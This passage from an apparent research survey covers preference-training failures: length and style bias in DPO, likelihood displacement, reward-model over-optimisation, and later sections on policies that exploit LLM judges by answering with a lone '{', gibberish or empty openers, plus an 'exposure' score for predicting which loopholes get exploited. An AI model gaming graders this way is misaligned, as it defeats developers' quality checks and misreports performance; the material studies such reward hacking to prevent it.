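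Their analysis of the first update shows how one behaviour can crowd out another. Let b_i be the difference between the two average representations for behaviour i. When training mixes several behaviours, the first update is proportional to the average of these vectors, b̄, and behaviour i benefits in proportion to the dot product b̄ · b_i. If two behaviours have vectors at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1, the dot products are 4.5 and 0.5, so the first behaviour gets nine times the benefit although it is only three times as distinguishable. In experiments with pairs of personas, the one with the higher priority learned faster, by a larger margin when the gap in priority was larger.

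Im and Li did not test length, and their models only had to produce "Yes" or "No", so applying their result to length is an inference, but a reasonable one. Extra length and bold text look much the same across prompts, so their contributions to the average update add up, while the contributions from correctness partly cancel because what makes an answer correct varies with the question.

The DPO loss also gives an easy feature a lasting advantage. Each pair's update has a weight of σ(−u), where u is the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser. The weight starts at 0.5. If the policy has already learned to favour length and this raises u to 2 for a pair with a longer winner, the weight drops to 0.12, and the policy learns about a quarter as much from the other differences between the two responses. This fits the early peak in Park's runs and the steadier improvement with the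 length penalty.

### Tests on newer models

Later studies have found the same kind of amplification in more recent open models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with DPO on labels from an ordinary reward model. In the example answers from AlpacaEval, length, bold text and the number of paragraphs all increased. When the labels came from a corrected reward model, the answers changed much less (Gemma 2 went from five paragraphs to six, and Llama 3 didn't change). These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the effect is.

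The choice of labeller can also matter. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on GPT-4o's labels with DPO on labels from a simple heuristic based on the size of the model that wrote each response. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. The paper attributes this to the known preference of LLM judges for long answers.

When model size determines the label, one model writes all the winners and another all the losers, so any habit that distinguishes the two models becomes a shortcut for predicting the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined such pairs from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo 2 families. Length was an easy shortcut in the Qwen and Gemma pairs. One Olmo 2 pair differed little in length but still gave poor results after DPO, and a simple classifier could tell the two models' answers apart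 by stylistic marks such as bold text and hash signs. The study didn't remove those marks and train again, so it shows only a correlation between style and the poor results.

Rafailov found that larger models rely less on length, so the problem might fade with scale. Neither that study nor Ferrara's can establish whether the trend continues in models the size of today's leading systems, because the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters in Rafailov's experiments and 8 billion in Ferrara's.

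### Correcting for a feature that developers can name

Once developers know which feature causes the problem, they can correct for it in the loss, as R-DPO does for length. SimPO uses the log-probability per token instead of the response's total, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as a direct remedy for length. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a length-normalised loss of this kind reduced the length problem but left the differences in style.

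Corrections for a bias can be weaker when training runs for several rounds. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied two corrections for length bias to iterative DPO. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened answers by about 1%, and R-DPO shortened them by about 6%.

Ferrara and colleagues generalised the idea to any feature that software can detect in a response. Their method, BA-DPO, gives each annotator k a bias θ_k towards the feature and trains on

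−log σ(u + θ_k · Δδ)

where Δδ is 1 if only the winner has the feature, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 otherwise. Training estimates the biases and the policy together. If an annotator who likes bold text picks the bold answer, the bias explains part of the choice and the policy learns less from it. If the same annotator picks the plain answer, the policy learns more. On the signature data, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real annotators, it removed about half of DPO's lengthening, without a loss in judged quality.

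They also proved that preference labels cannot fix how much a policy should favour a feature. Adding a constant c to the reward of every response with the feature and subtracting c from every annotator's bias leaves the predicted probability of every label unchanged, but it multiplies the policy's odds in favour of the feature by e^(c/β). In the 60% example, c = 0.405 and β = 0.1 give a factor of 58. The labels fit equally well with a policy that has no preference for the longer response and with one that favours it 58 to 1. Developers have to decide on other grounds whether length deserves any reward. By default BA-DPO keeps the rate of the reference policy, but developers can set a different target.

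Causal methods make the correction in the reward model instead. To make rewards independent of a spurious factor such as length, Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by that factor. During training, they penalize the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two distributions, for every pair of bins. The penalty is zero when the reward model's outputs have the same distribution in each bin. They tried an unconditional version, which compares all responses together, and a conditional version, which compares preferred responses with preferred responses and rejected responses with rejected responses.

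In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." was added to the winning response 80% of the time and to the losing one otherwise, and a model was then trained with PPO. A sycophancy measure based on how often the phrase appeared in 50 samples per test prompt was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The model had already learned the phrase by imitating winning responses before PPO, so the penalty had to reduce its existing use of the phrase as well as keep PPO from reinforcing it.

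The conditional version was less successful on film reviews, where Wang and colleagues had made every positive example mention a particular concept. On reviews that mentioned "acting", the ordinary reward model was 71.8% accurate, the conditional version 60.6%, and the unconditional version 86.2%. Neither version was better throughout, so developers would need to test both on their own data.

A correction for length bias can also make the bias worse on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to find and subtract the part of a reward that depends on length. On a benchmark unlike the data used to build the probe, the correction raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44 in one Llama-based reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. By contrast, several Skywork reward models that had already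 been trained against length bias showed signs of overcorrection, which the probe slightly reduced.

All of these methods need someone to name the feature. The signatures in Ferrara's data suggested both gender and race, and when the team named only one, the policy kept the other bias and part of the named one. R-DPO has the same limit, since it can shorten answers but has no term for bold text or flattery.

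Collecting different comparisons may correct a bias without anyone having to name it. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere. Their algorithm selects the recordings whose human rankings would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. It had a higher average return than standard training on all six tasks, but with five runs per task the statistical evidence was weak. The method assumes that the rankings contain little noise, and it works only if some recording distinguishes reaching the goal from having still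 water, such as one where the agent stops in the wrong place.

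## Can offline training produce errors that its data does not favour?

Offline training can produce errors that its data does not favour, in at least two ways. A single label may be wrong by chance, or the loss may leave the probability of unlabelled responses almost unconstrained. Neither error requires a systematic bias in the labels or a policy that samples its own answers and has them scored. By contrast, when DPO lengthens answers, the labels have usually favoured length slightly across thousands of pairs, and training magnifies that preference.

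### One misleading label

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose true reward is one point lower still wins 27% of comparisons. This noise averages out over hundreds of comparisons, but not for a response that appears only once. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two resulting errors. In Type I reward hacking, training promotes a poor response that looks good by chance. In Type II, training suppresses a good response that looks bad by chance.

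The proof that Type I can happen uses a three-armed bandit, a standard toy problem with three options and fixed rewards. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A worth 1 and B and C worth 0. The dataset has N comparisons, each of which pits A against B with probability 1 − 1/N and A against C with probability 1/N, so it covers A thoroughly and C hardly at all. The chance of exactly one comparison between A and C is at least 1/e, about 37%, and C wins that comparison 27% of the time. So with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%, the only evidence about C is a single comparison in which it beat A.

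The policy gives each answer a weight between 1 and e (about 2.72) and picks answers in proportion to their weights. The best policy gives A weight e and the others weight 1, which earns an average reward of e/(2 + e) ≈ 0.58. After the misleading label, DPO raises C's weight to e as well, and the average reward falls to e/(1 + 2e) ≈ 0.42. The loss of 0.15 is more than a quarter of the achievable reward. This case is favourable to DPO, because the proof assumes that an oracle has already revealed the correct weights for A and B.

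Raising β doesn't help, because a record of one win and no losses has infinite odds, which no finite reward gap can reproduce. At any β, the loss keeps falling as C's probability rises relative to A's, so DPO stops only at the largest weight on C that the policy allows. SimPO fails in the same way. IPO (identity preference optimisation) targets a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever larger one. That gap is still positive, so IPO also gives C as much weight as it can.

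In Type II, answer C has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. The starting policy is already the best possible, with an average reward of 0.58. If C loses its only comparison, which again has a probability of at least about 10%, DPO lowers C's probability until all three answers are equally likely. Training therefore lowers the average reward to 0.33. For some settings of IPO, the guaranteed loss is smaller but still above 0.1.

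These results hold for any N of three or more because the example makes C rarer as the dataset grows, so the expected number of comparisons involving C stays at one. If C kept a fixed share of the data, more comparisons would correct the mistake.

A penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how much evidence the data contains about each response. In one version of the bandit, the starting policy was already optimal and DPO still moved away from it. A method with a stronger penalty does have an earlier guarantee, but Rashidinejad and Tian note that the guarantee assumes the starting policy wrote the logged responses. That assumption fails when developers reuse data that other models wrote, as they often do.

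### A remedy for thin evidence

Their remedy, POWER-DL, has a part for each error. The POWER part trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. This reduces to a loss like DPO's, computed on log-probabilities per token, plus a term with weight η that raises the likelihood of the preferred responses. In the Type I example, C wins only once, so the extra term pulls the policy back towards A and B, which win far more often. POWER finds the best policy in this example whenever η exceeds (2 + e)/(N − (2 + e)), which is about 0.05 for N = 100 comparisons.

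The same term does not help with Type II, because a good answer that rarely appears among the winners looks just like a poor one. POWER alone still loses more than 0.2 in that example. The second part, dynamic labels (the DL in the name), therefore starts each label at full strength and gradually moves it during training towards the value at which it would no longer change the policy. If the data compares a pair often, the policy learns the preference before the label has moved far. For a rare pair, the label moves first and the policy stays close to where it began.

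Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on Llama-3-8B models with two datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). In the "base" runs, the starting model had learned only to imitate example answers, and other models had written the pairs. In the "instruct" runs, the starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which wrote 5 or 10 answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst. Each cell gives two win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, first the length-adjusted rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

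| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 / 2.4 | 33.4 / 23.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 33.4 / 23.0 |
| DPO | 18.5 / 10.0 | 40.9 / 29.6 | 22.5 / 13.3 | 44.2 / 38.4 |
| SimPO | 25.4 / 13.7 | 43.2 / 32.6 | 24.4 / 16.4 | 43.2 / 26.8 |
| POWER | 29.6 / 19.0 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 46.9 / 38.0 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 / 21.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 | 27.0 / 17.3 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

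POWER-DL beat DPO in every comparison, by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, though one rival scored a point higher than POWER-DL on Arena-Hard in the HelpSteer2 instruct runs. POWER-DL also improved or preserved scores on school mathematics, where SimPO sometimes lowered them considerably.

The experiments don't show whether these gains come from fewer chance errors, because they did not measure how many labels were misleading or what effect those labels had. The AlpacaEval gains over DPO were 13.0 and 6.3 points on the small dataset and 4.5 and 4.8 on the large one, as one would expect if noise matters more with fewer labels, but the datasets differ in other ways. POWER also corrects for length per token, as SimPO does, and this may account for some of the gain. SimPO fails in the bandit but still got about half of POWER-DL's gain in the first column. Dynamic labels,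 the part aimed most directly at thin evidence, added 2.0 to 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.

The theory behind dynamic labels applies only to a bandit, where the learner sees the same pair many times. In real preference data, most responses appear in a single pair, so how well the data covers a response depends on how the network generalises from similar responses.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

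Even if every label were correct, the labels would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so a model trained on them could still make extrapolation errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns of this for both direct preference objectives and separate reward models.

Rafailov and colleagues show in their over-optimisation study why the problem is severe for DPO. A policy can be described by a list of its log-ratios to the reference policy, with one entry for every possible response to every prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the two entries in each labelled pair. There are vastly more entries than pairs, so many changes to the list leave every difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged. These changes form the null space of the data. For example, the log-ratios of a pair's winner and loser can fall by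 the same amount, and the loss doesn't determine which other responses then gain probability.

Their simplest case has one prompt, three responses and two labels that contradict each other, y1 over y2 and y2 over y1. The loss is at its lowest whenever the two log-ratios are equal. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the probability, all of these policies fit the labels equally well:

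| Probability of y1, y2, y3 | Loss per label | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Rafailov and colleagues give the extreme version of the last row, (0, 0, 1), which a policy can approach arbitrarily closely. A policy that almost always writes y3 has the minimum loss, even though no label mentions y3. The general proposition requires that some change to the policy lowers the probability of a labelled response without changing the loss, which conflicting labels allow. It also requires that every prompt has a response missing from the data, which is nearly always true.

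The objective that DPO starts from would score the first row higher because it penalises the divergence in the KL column, which is measured on the policy's own responses, including y3. DPO evaluates the log-ratio only on logged responses, so its loss does not account for the probability that has moved to y3. A separate reward model also lacks data on y3, but the KL penalty in an online run still applies when the policy generates it.

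The three-response case proves only that the loss permits such a drift. A run that began in the first row would stay there, because the two labels cancel and the update is zero. To test whether training does drift, Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree that imitates writing a response token by token. At each of three steps, a recurrent neural network chooses one of three actions. They first trained the network to imitate three demonstrated paths, then ran offline preference training on a single comparison between two of them. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops rewarding the winner once it leads by a fixed margin, with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

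All three methods moved substantial probability onto paths that were not in the data, mostly onto a few of them. The probability of the two compared paths, including the preferred one, often fell. DPO sometimes kept much of its probability on the preferred path, but results varied between runs even with the same β. Training on one comparison is a deliberately extreme shortage of data, so the size of the drift is weak evidence about real models. However, the labels were identical in every run, so they cannot explain the variation between runs.

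### Where the probability goes in language models

Offline training also lowers the probability of preferred responses in real language models. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

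In their single-prompt experiments, where training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes", probability moved sometimes to tokens with a similar meaning and sometimes to tokens with a different one. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". These figures are averages over ten runs with different prompts. Earlier work had attributed such drops to limited model capacity, to many training samples or multi-token responses, or to the initial imitation stage. Here each response was one token and each run used one prompt, and the effect also appeared without the imitation stage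 and with IPO in place of DPO.

The cause lies in how a language model represents words. Each token has a vector, and the model scores a token by the dot product of that vector with its internal state. One DPO step on a single-token pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented example, the first coordinate stands for affirmation and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.2, 1). The step for "No" over "Never" is (0.2, −1), which points slightly towards affirmation because "Never" is the more negative word. It changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, that of "No" by −0.2 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown, which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both.

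Pairs of similar responses are therefore the risky ones. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). They sum the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement in UltraFeedback and another dataset, while other similarity measures did not. When safety training more than halved a model's refusal rate, removing the pairs with high scores prevented this drop. Removing them also worked better than adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred responses' likelihood.

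In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose constraining the policy's internal states directly. They argue that token probabilities are a poor measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved, since "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean much the same. Their method, GANPO, trains small classifiers to tell the policy's internal states from the reference policy's, and penalises the policy when the classifiers succeed. It improved AlpacaEval 2 scores across several models, and they report that it is more robust to noise and to changes in the data. But it compares the states only on the logged responses, so it constrains the policy on unlabelled responses only indirectly.

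### When is a falling likelihood harmful?

Falling likelihood is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO greatly lowered the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses, on test data as well as during training. Some fall is unavoidable. If the reference policy has already learned to imitate the preferred responses, the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability on those responses is approximately minus the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, measured on the reference policy's responses. This average starts near zero and can only fall as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality at first improved as the average fell and then declined, so some of the fall accompanies useful learning.

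Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reached a similar result on Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, at six settings each, and compared the likelihood each model gave to preferred responses with its chance of beating other models' answers. The best models usually had middling likelihoods. Models with high likelihoods recalled facts better, but those with somewhat lower likelihoods gave more varied answers and won more often. A proprietary reward model judged the answers, so any errors it made affect the win rates.

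Answer length did not correlate significantly with the likelihood of the preferred responses in either model. This suggests that displacement is not just the length problem measured in another way.

The entropy over the ten most likely next tokens measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. Under DPO and IPO it rose at first and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in wins. Shi and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that tokens from the preferred responses have become less likely than other candidates. Under the hinge loss the entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' total probability shrank, which makes answers more random and can lead a model to switch languages mid-answer. They suggest stopping training when the entropy falls or the total probability shrinks.

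### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues ran the broadest test of how offline training degrades. They trained the three Pythia models from the previous section on about 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. Training made one pass through the data, and after each quarter of it, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with those in the dataset.

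The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for all three losses. Many runs with a loose KL budget performed best after only a quarter of the data, then declined in quality as KL divergence kept growing. The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to online training in 2023 also matched these curves. Gemma 2 2B showed the same trend on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

The smallest model moved furthest at a given β, performed worst and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation.

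This rise and fall, which the length penalty did not remove, can't by itself show whether the models were amplifying a bias in the labels or drifting beyond the data, since either would lower quality as the policy moves further away. Stronger evidence is that, within each model size, summary quality had little or no relation to the loss or to how accurately the implicit reward predicted the labels. If policies that fit the labels equally well can write better or worse summaries, much of the difference must come from something the labels don't control.

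Rafailov and colleagues suggest how offline training could produce errors that its data does not favour. In a theory that treats each token as a decision, the policy's probability for a token depends on the values of all possible continuations, including those missing from the data. These values are combined in a soft average, weighted by the reference policy, that approaches the highest value as β shrinks. Suppose one continuation with a reference probability of 1% is wrongly valued at 1, and all the others are correctly valued at 0. The average is about 0.02 at β = 1 and about 0.54 at β = 0.1, so one rare error can dominate the average when β is small. Rafailov and colleagues offer this mechanism as an interpretation and don't measure it.

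### How far "offline means inherited" holds

By the definition given earlier, offline training can't produce a discovered exploit, but the labels may not explain every fault in a DPO-trained model. They are a reasonable first guess for longer answers or more lists, where counts in the data predict the direction of the change, but a poor one for behaviour that the labels disfavoured or did not cover, such as the fall in refusals after safety training.

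Chance errors are harder to classify. In the bandit, a label favoured the bad response, so an audit of the data would find support for it, and in that narrow sense the policy inherited the error. But a second annotator would probably reverse that label, while they would probably share the first annotator's preference about length.

The evidence for chance errors consists of a constructed example and benchmark gains that have other possible explanations. Experiments on several language models demonstrate displacement, but the largest shifts come from training on a single prompt. None of these studies estimates what share of the faults in an ordinary offline run comes from either mechanism, and Liu and colleagues still list the amplification of estimation errors in training as an open problem.

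Displacement and a learned preference for length need mostly different remedies. Relabelling pairs to remove the length preference would not prevent displacement, because correctly labelled pairs can cause it. The CHES filter instead discards pairs whose two responses are too similar.

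## How does a policy trained online find an error in its reward model?

Online training can amplify an error in the reward model. If the reward model overrates a bad response, the update makes that response more common, so it appears more often in later batches and earns more undeserved reward. For this loop to start, the policy only has to write the bad response often enough by chance.

A simple model shows why the start can take so long. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number for each possible response and picks each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. The average update raises a response's number in proportion to p × A, where p is the response's current probability and A is how far its reward exceeds the average. Rare responses gain little because the policy seldom writes them. As a result, p grows at a rate proportional to p², and the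 first tenfold increase takes about 90% of the time the response needs to become common. A training log would show almost nothing for a long time and then a surge. In a real network, an update to one response also affects similar ones, so the timing will differ.

### The gap between score and quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as this loop runs. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken too many human judgements, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimised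 GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty set to zero in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, with the proxy choosing among the n answers. Picking the best of n moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

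best-of-n: gold reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the paper, renamed to avoid confusion with the KL penalty β) depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas the gold reward rises and then falls. For best-of-n it peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

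Proxy reward models with more parameters or more preference data led to higher gold rewards and a smaller decline. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance at predicting the labels. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiments compared only these two policy sizes.

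Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from a policy that the previous step has changed. Best-of-n can only pick from what the starting policy writes, but reinforcement learning can move towards a kind of answer that the starting policy almost never produces, provided the answers along the way also score well.

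A gold reward below the proxy score can have two quite different causes. One is selection noise, which Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high scores then also selects for lucky noise, and each extra point of score brings only

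Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. Quality still never falls, however hard one selects.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a different cause, extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails far from its training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy rewards length without limit, even where extra words no longer help. They link this failure to the constant b, which shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger.

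Because the gold model supplied every label, labelling mistakes can't explain the decline. But the decline doesn't have to come from discovered exploits either. In the length example, the labels favoured longer answers, and the policy extended that preference to lengths the data didn't cover. The gold reward curves can't distinguish this case from one in which the policy found a behaviour that the labels never favoured.

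When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

How far a policy can usefully move also depends on the amount of preference data. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

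√(min(K, log M))

where K is the KL budget and M the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws lies on average no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The labels carry no information about any other response, so a KL budget well beyond log M buys nothing more. The logarithm grows slowly, and ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

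The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments where models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from a 70-billion-parameter model's labels. But Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n and by directly reweighting the starting policy's responses, so their result describes how much a given dataset can support, not how a reinforcement learning run searches.

### The optimum and the finite run

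Suppose the starting policy writes a worthless pattern once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores it 2 points above everything else. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the pattern by e^10, or about 22,000, and writes it about 69% of the time.

With 300 updates of 256 responses each, the policy writes only 76,800 responses. If the policy didn't change, the pattern would appear about 8 times, or once every 39 updates. Those few rewards might start the loop, but updates that favour other responses may also remove the pattern before it reappears. A pattern with a starting probability of one in a million would still have a probability of about 2% under the optimal policy, but there is about a 93% chance that it would never appear in the run.

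Without a KL penalty, the optimum is an even poorer guide to what the policy will learn. It puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, however rare, and a training run of ordinary length won't reach that optimum unless the policy samples the response.

General theorems about reward hacking can show that exploitative policies exist without showing whether a training run will reach them. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Aouad and colleagues summarise the result as saying that two nontrivial rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. A learned reward model will hardly ever meet that condition, so some policy that exploits it almost always exists. This result holds regardless of how training moves from one policy to another.

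### Judges that accept empty answers

Some errors are easy to find once someone tests for them. After the collapsed run described earlier, Zhao and colleagues gave judges ten strings that contain no answer, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word for "solution" in four languages. Each judge saw a question from one of five benchmarks, a reference answer and one of the strings, which it should always have rejected.

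| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for any one string and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

As a judge, Claude 4 Sonnet most often accepted a wrong answer when the answer given to competition mathematics problems was a single blank space. Ordinary tests of a judge miss such errors because they contain ordinary answers. On a sample of model-written responses, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance), was 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90.

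Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with fairly low acceptance of empty answers, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more of them. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions.

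A policy may never exploit a flaw that a tester finds. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* while trying to improve a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a program to compare each answer with the reference. Such programs reject many correct answers written in unusual formats, so a small language model rechecked the rejected answers. When an off-the-shelf model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did the rechecking, the policy's best average score on six benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the program alone.

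They then fine-tuned the small model to judge. Its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the policy's best score fell to 55.6. After about 450 updates the training reward surged while GPT-4o's grades for the policy's responses did not, and by the end of the run those grades had dropped steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The fine-tuned judge had accepted these answers, which the program had correctly rejected.

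Huang and colleagues next tested 13 kinds of worthless answer on a range of judges, using 471 problems. The off-the-shelf judge, which no policy had exploited, accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, and the fine-tuned judge 29.5%. For gibberish, the rates were 20.8% and 10.6%. The policy exploited gibberish against the fine-tuned judge even though fine-tuning had about halved the judge's acceptance of it.

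Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf judge. They also found a much safer type of judge, xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing reasoning first. It accepted almost none of the worthless answers, and in a run that used it as the reward, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades.

### Exposure

Another explanation for the contrast is that a flaw matters only if the policy stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a forecast that developers can make before training. They define the exposure of a pattern as

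exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

where N is the number of responses per update, the propensity is how often the starting policy writes the pattern, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. The result is the number of wrongly rewarded responses to expect in each update at the start of the run.

Suppose a policy answers with a lone "{" 1.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge accepted this string on 63% of problems. With 256 responses per update, exposure is 256 × 0.012 × 0.63, or about 1.9. That is close to 1.92, the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw any exploitation in their main runs.

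They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 families of worthless answers, 13 from Huang's tests and one from Zhao's, which consists of openers such as "Thought process:". For each family they chose one string and measured how often each judge accepted it on 471 problems. A program the policy never had access to checked which answers were correct.

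On its own, the policy rarely wrote these patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses, about one in 9,200, belonged to any of the 14 families. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the total exposure would have been under 0.03.

So the team deliberately raised the propensities before each run by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the chosen strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They divided the 14 patterns into three groups and rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so every pattern had a high share in one version and a low share in another, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it. They then sampled 4,000 responses from each fine-tuned policy on each set of problems to measure the actual propensities.

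The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 updates, with 32 prompts and 8 responses per prompt. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. Of these runs, 24 used the four core judges, 12 on hard problems and 12 on easy ones. Another 9 tested three held-out judges, and the remaining 3 started from policies without seeded patterns. Every ten updates, the team tested the policy on 200 responses. They counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

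Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table compares the scores that might have predicted it. The second column shows how often each score ranked the first exploited pattern highest. The third column covers only the 24 core runs and shows the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scored higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one.

| Score | Named the first exploited pattern | Separated exploited from unexploited patterns |
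|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | Same for every pattern | 0.379 |

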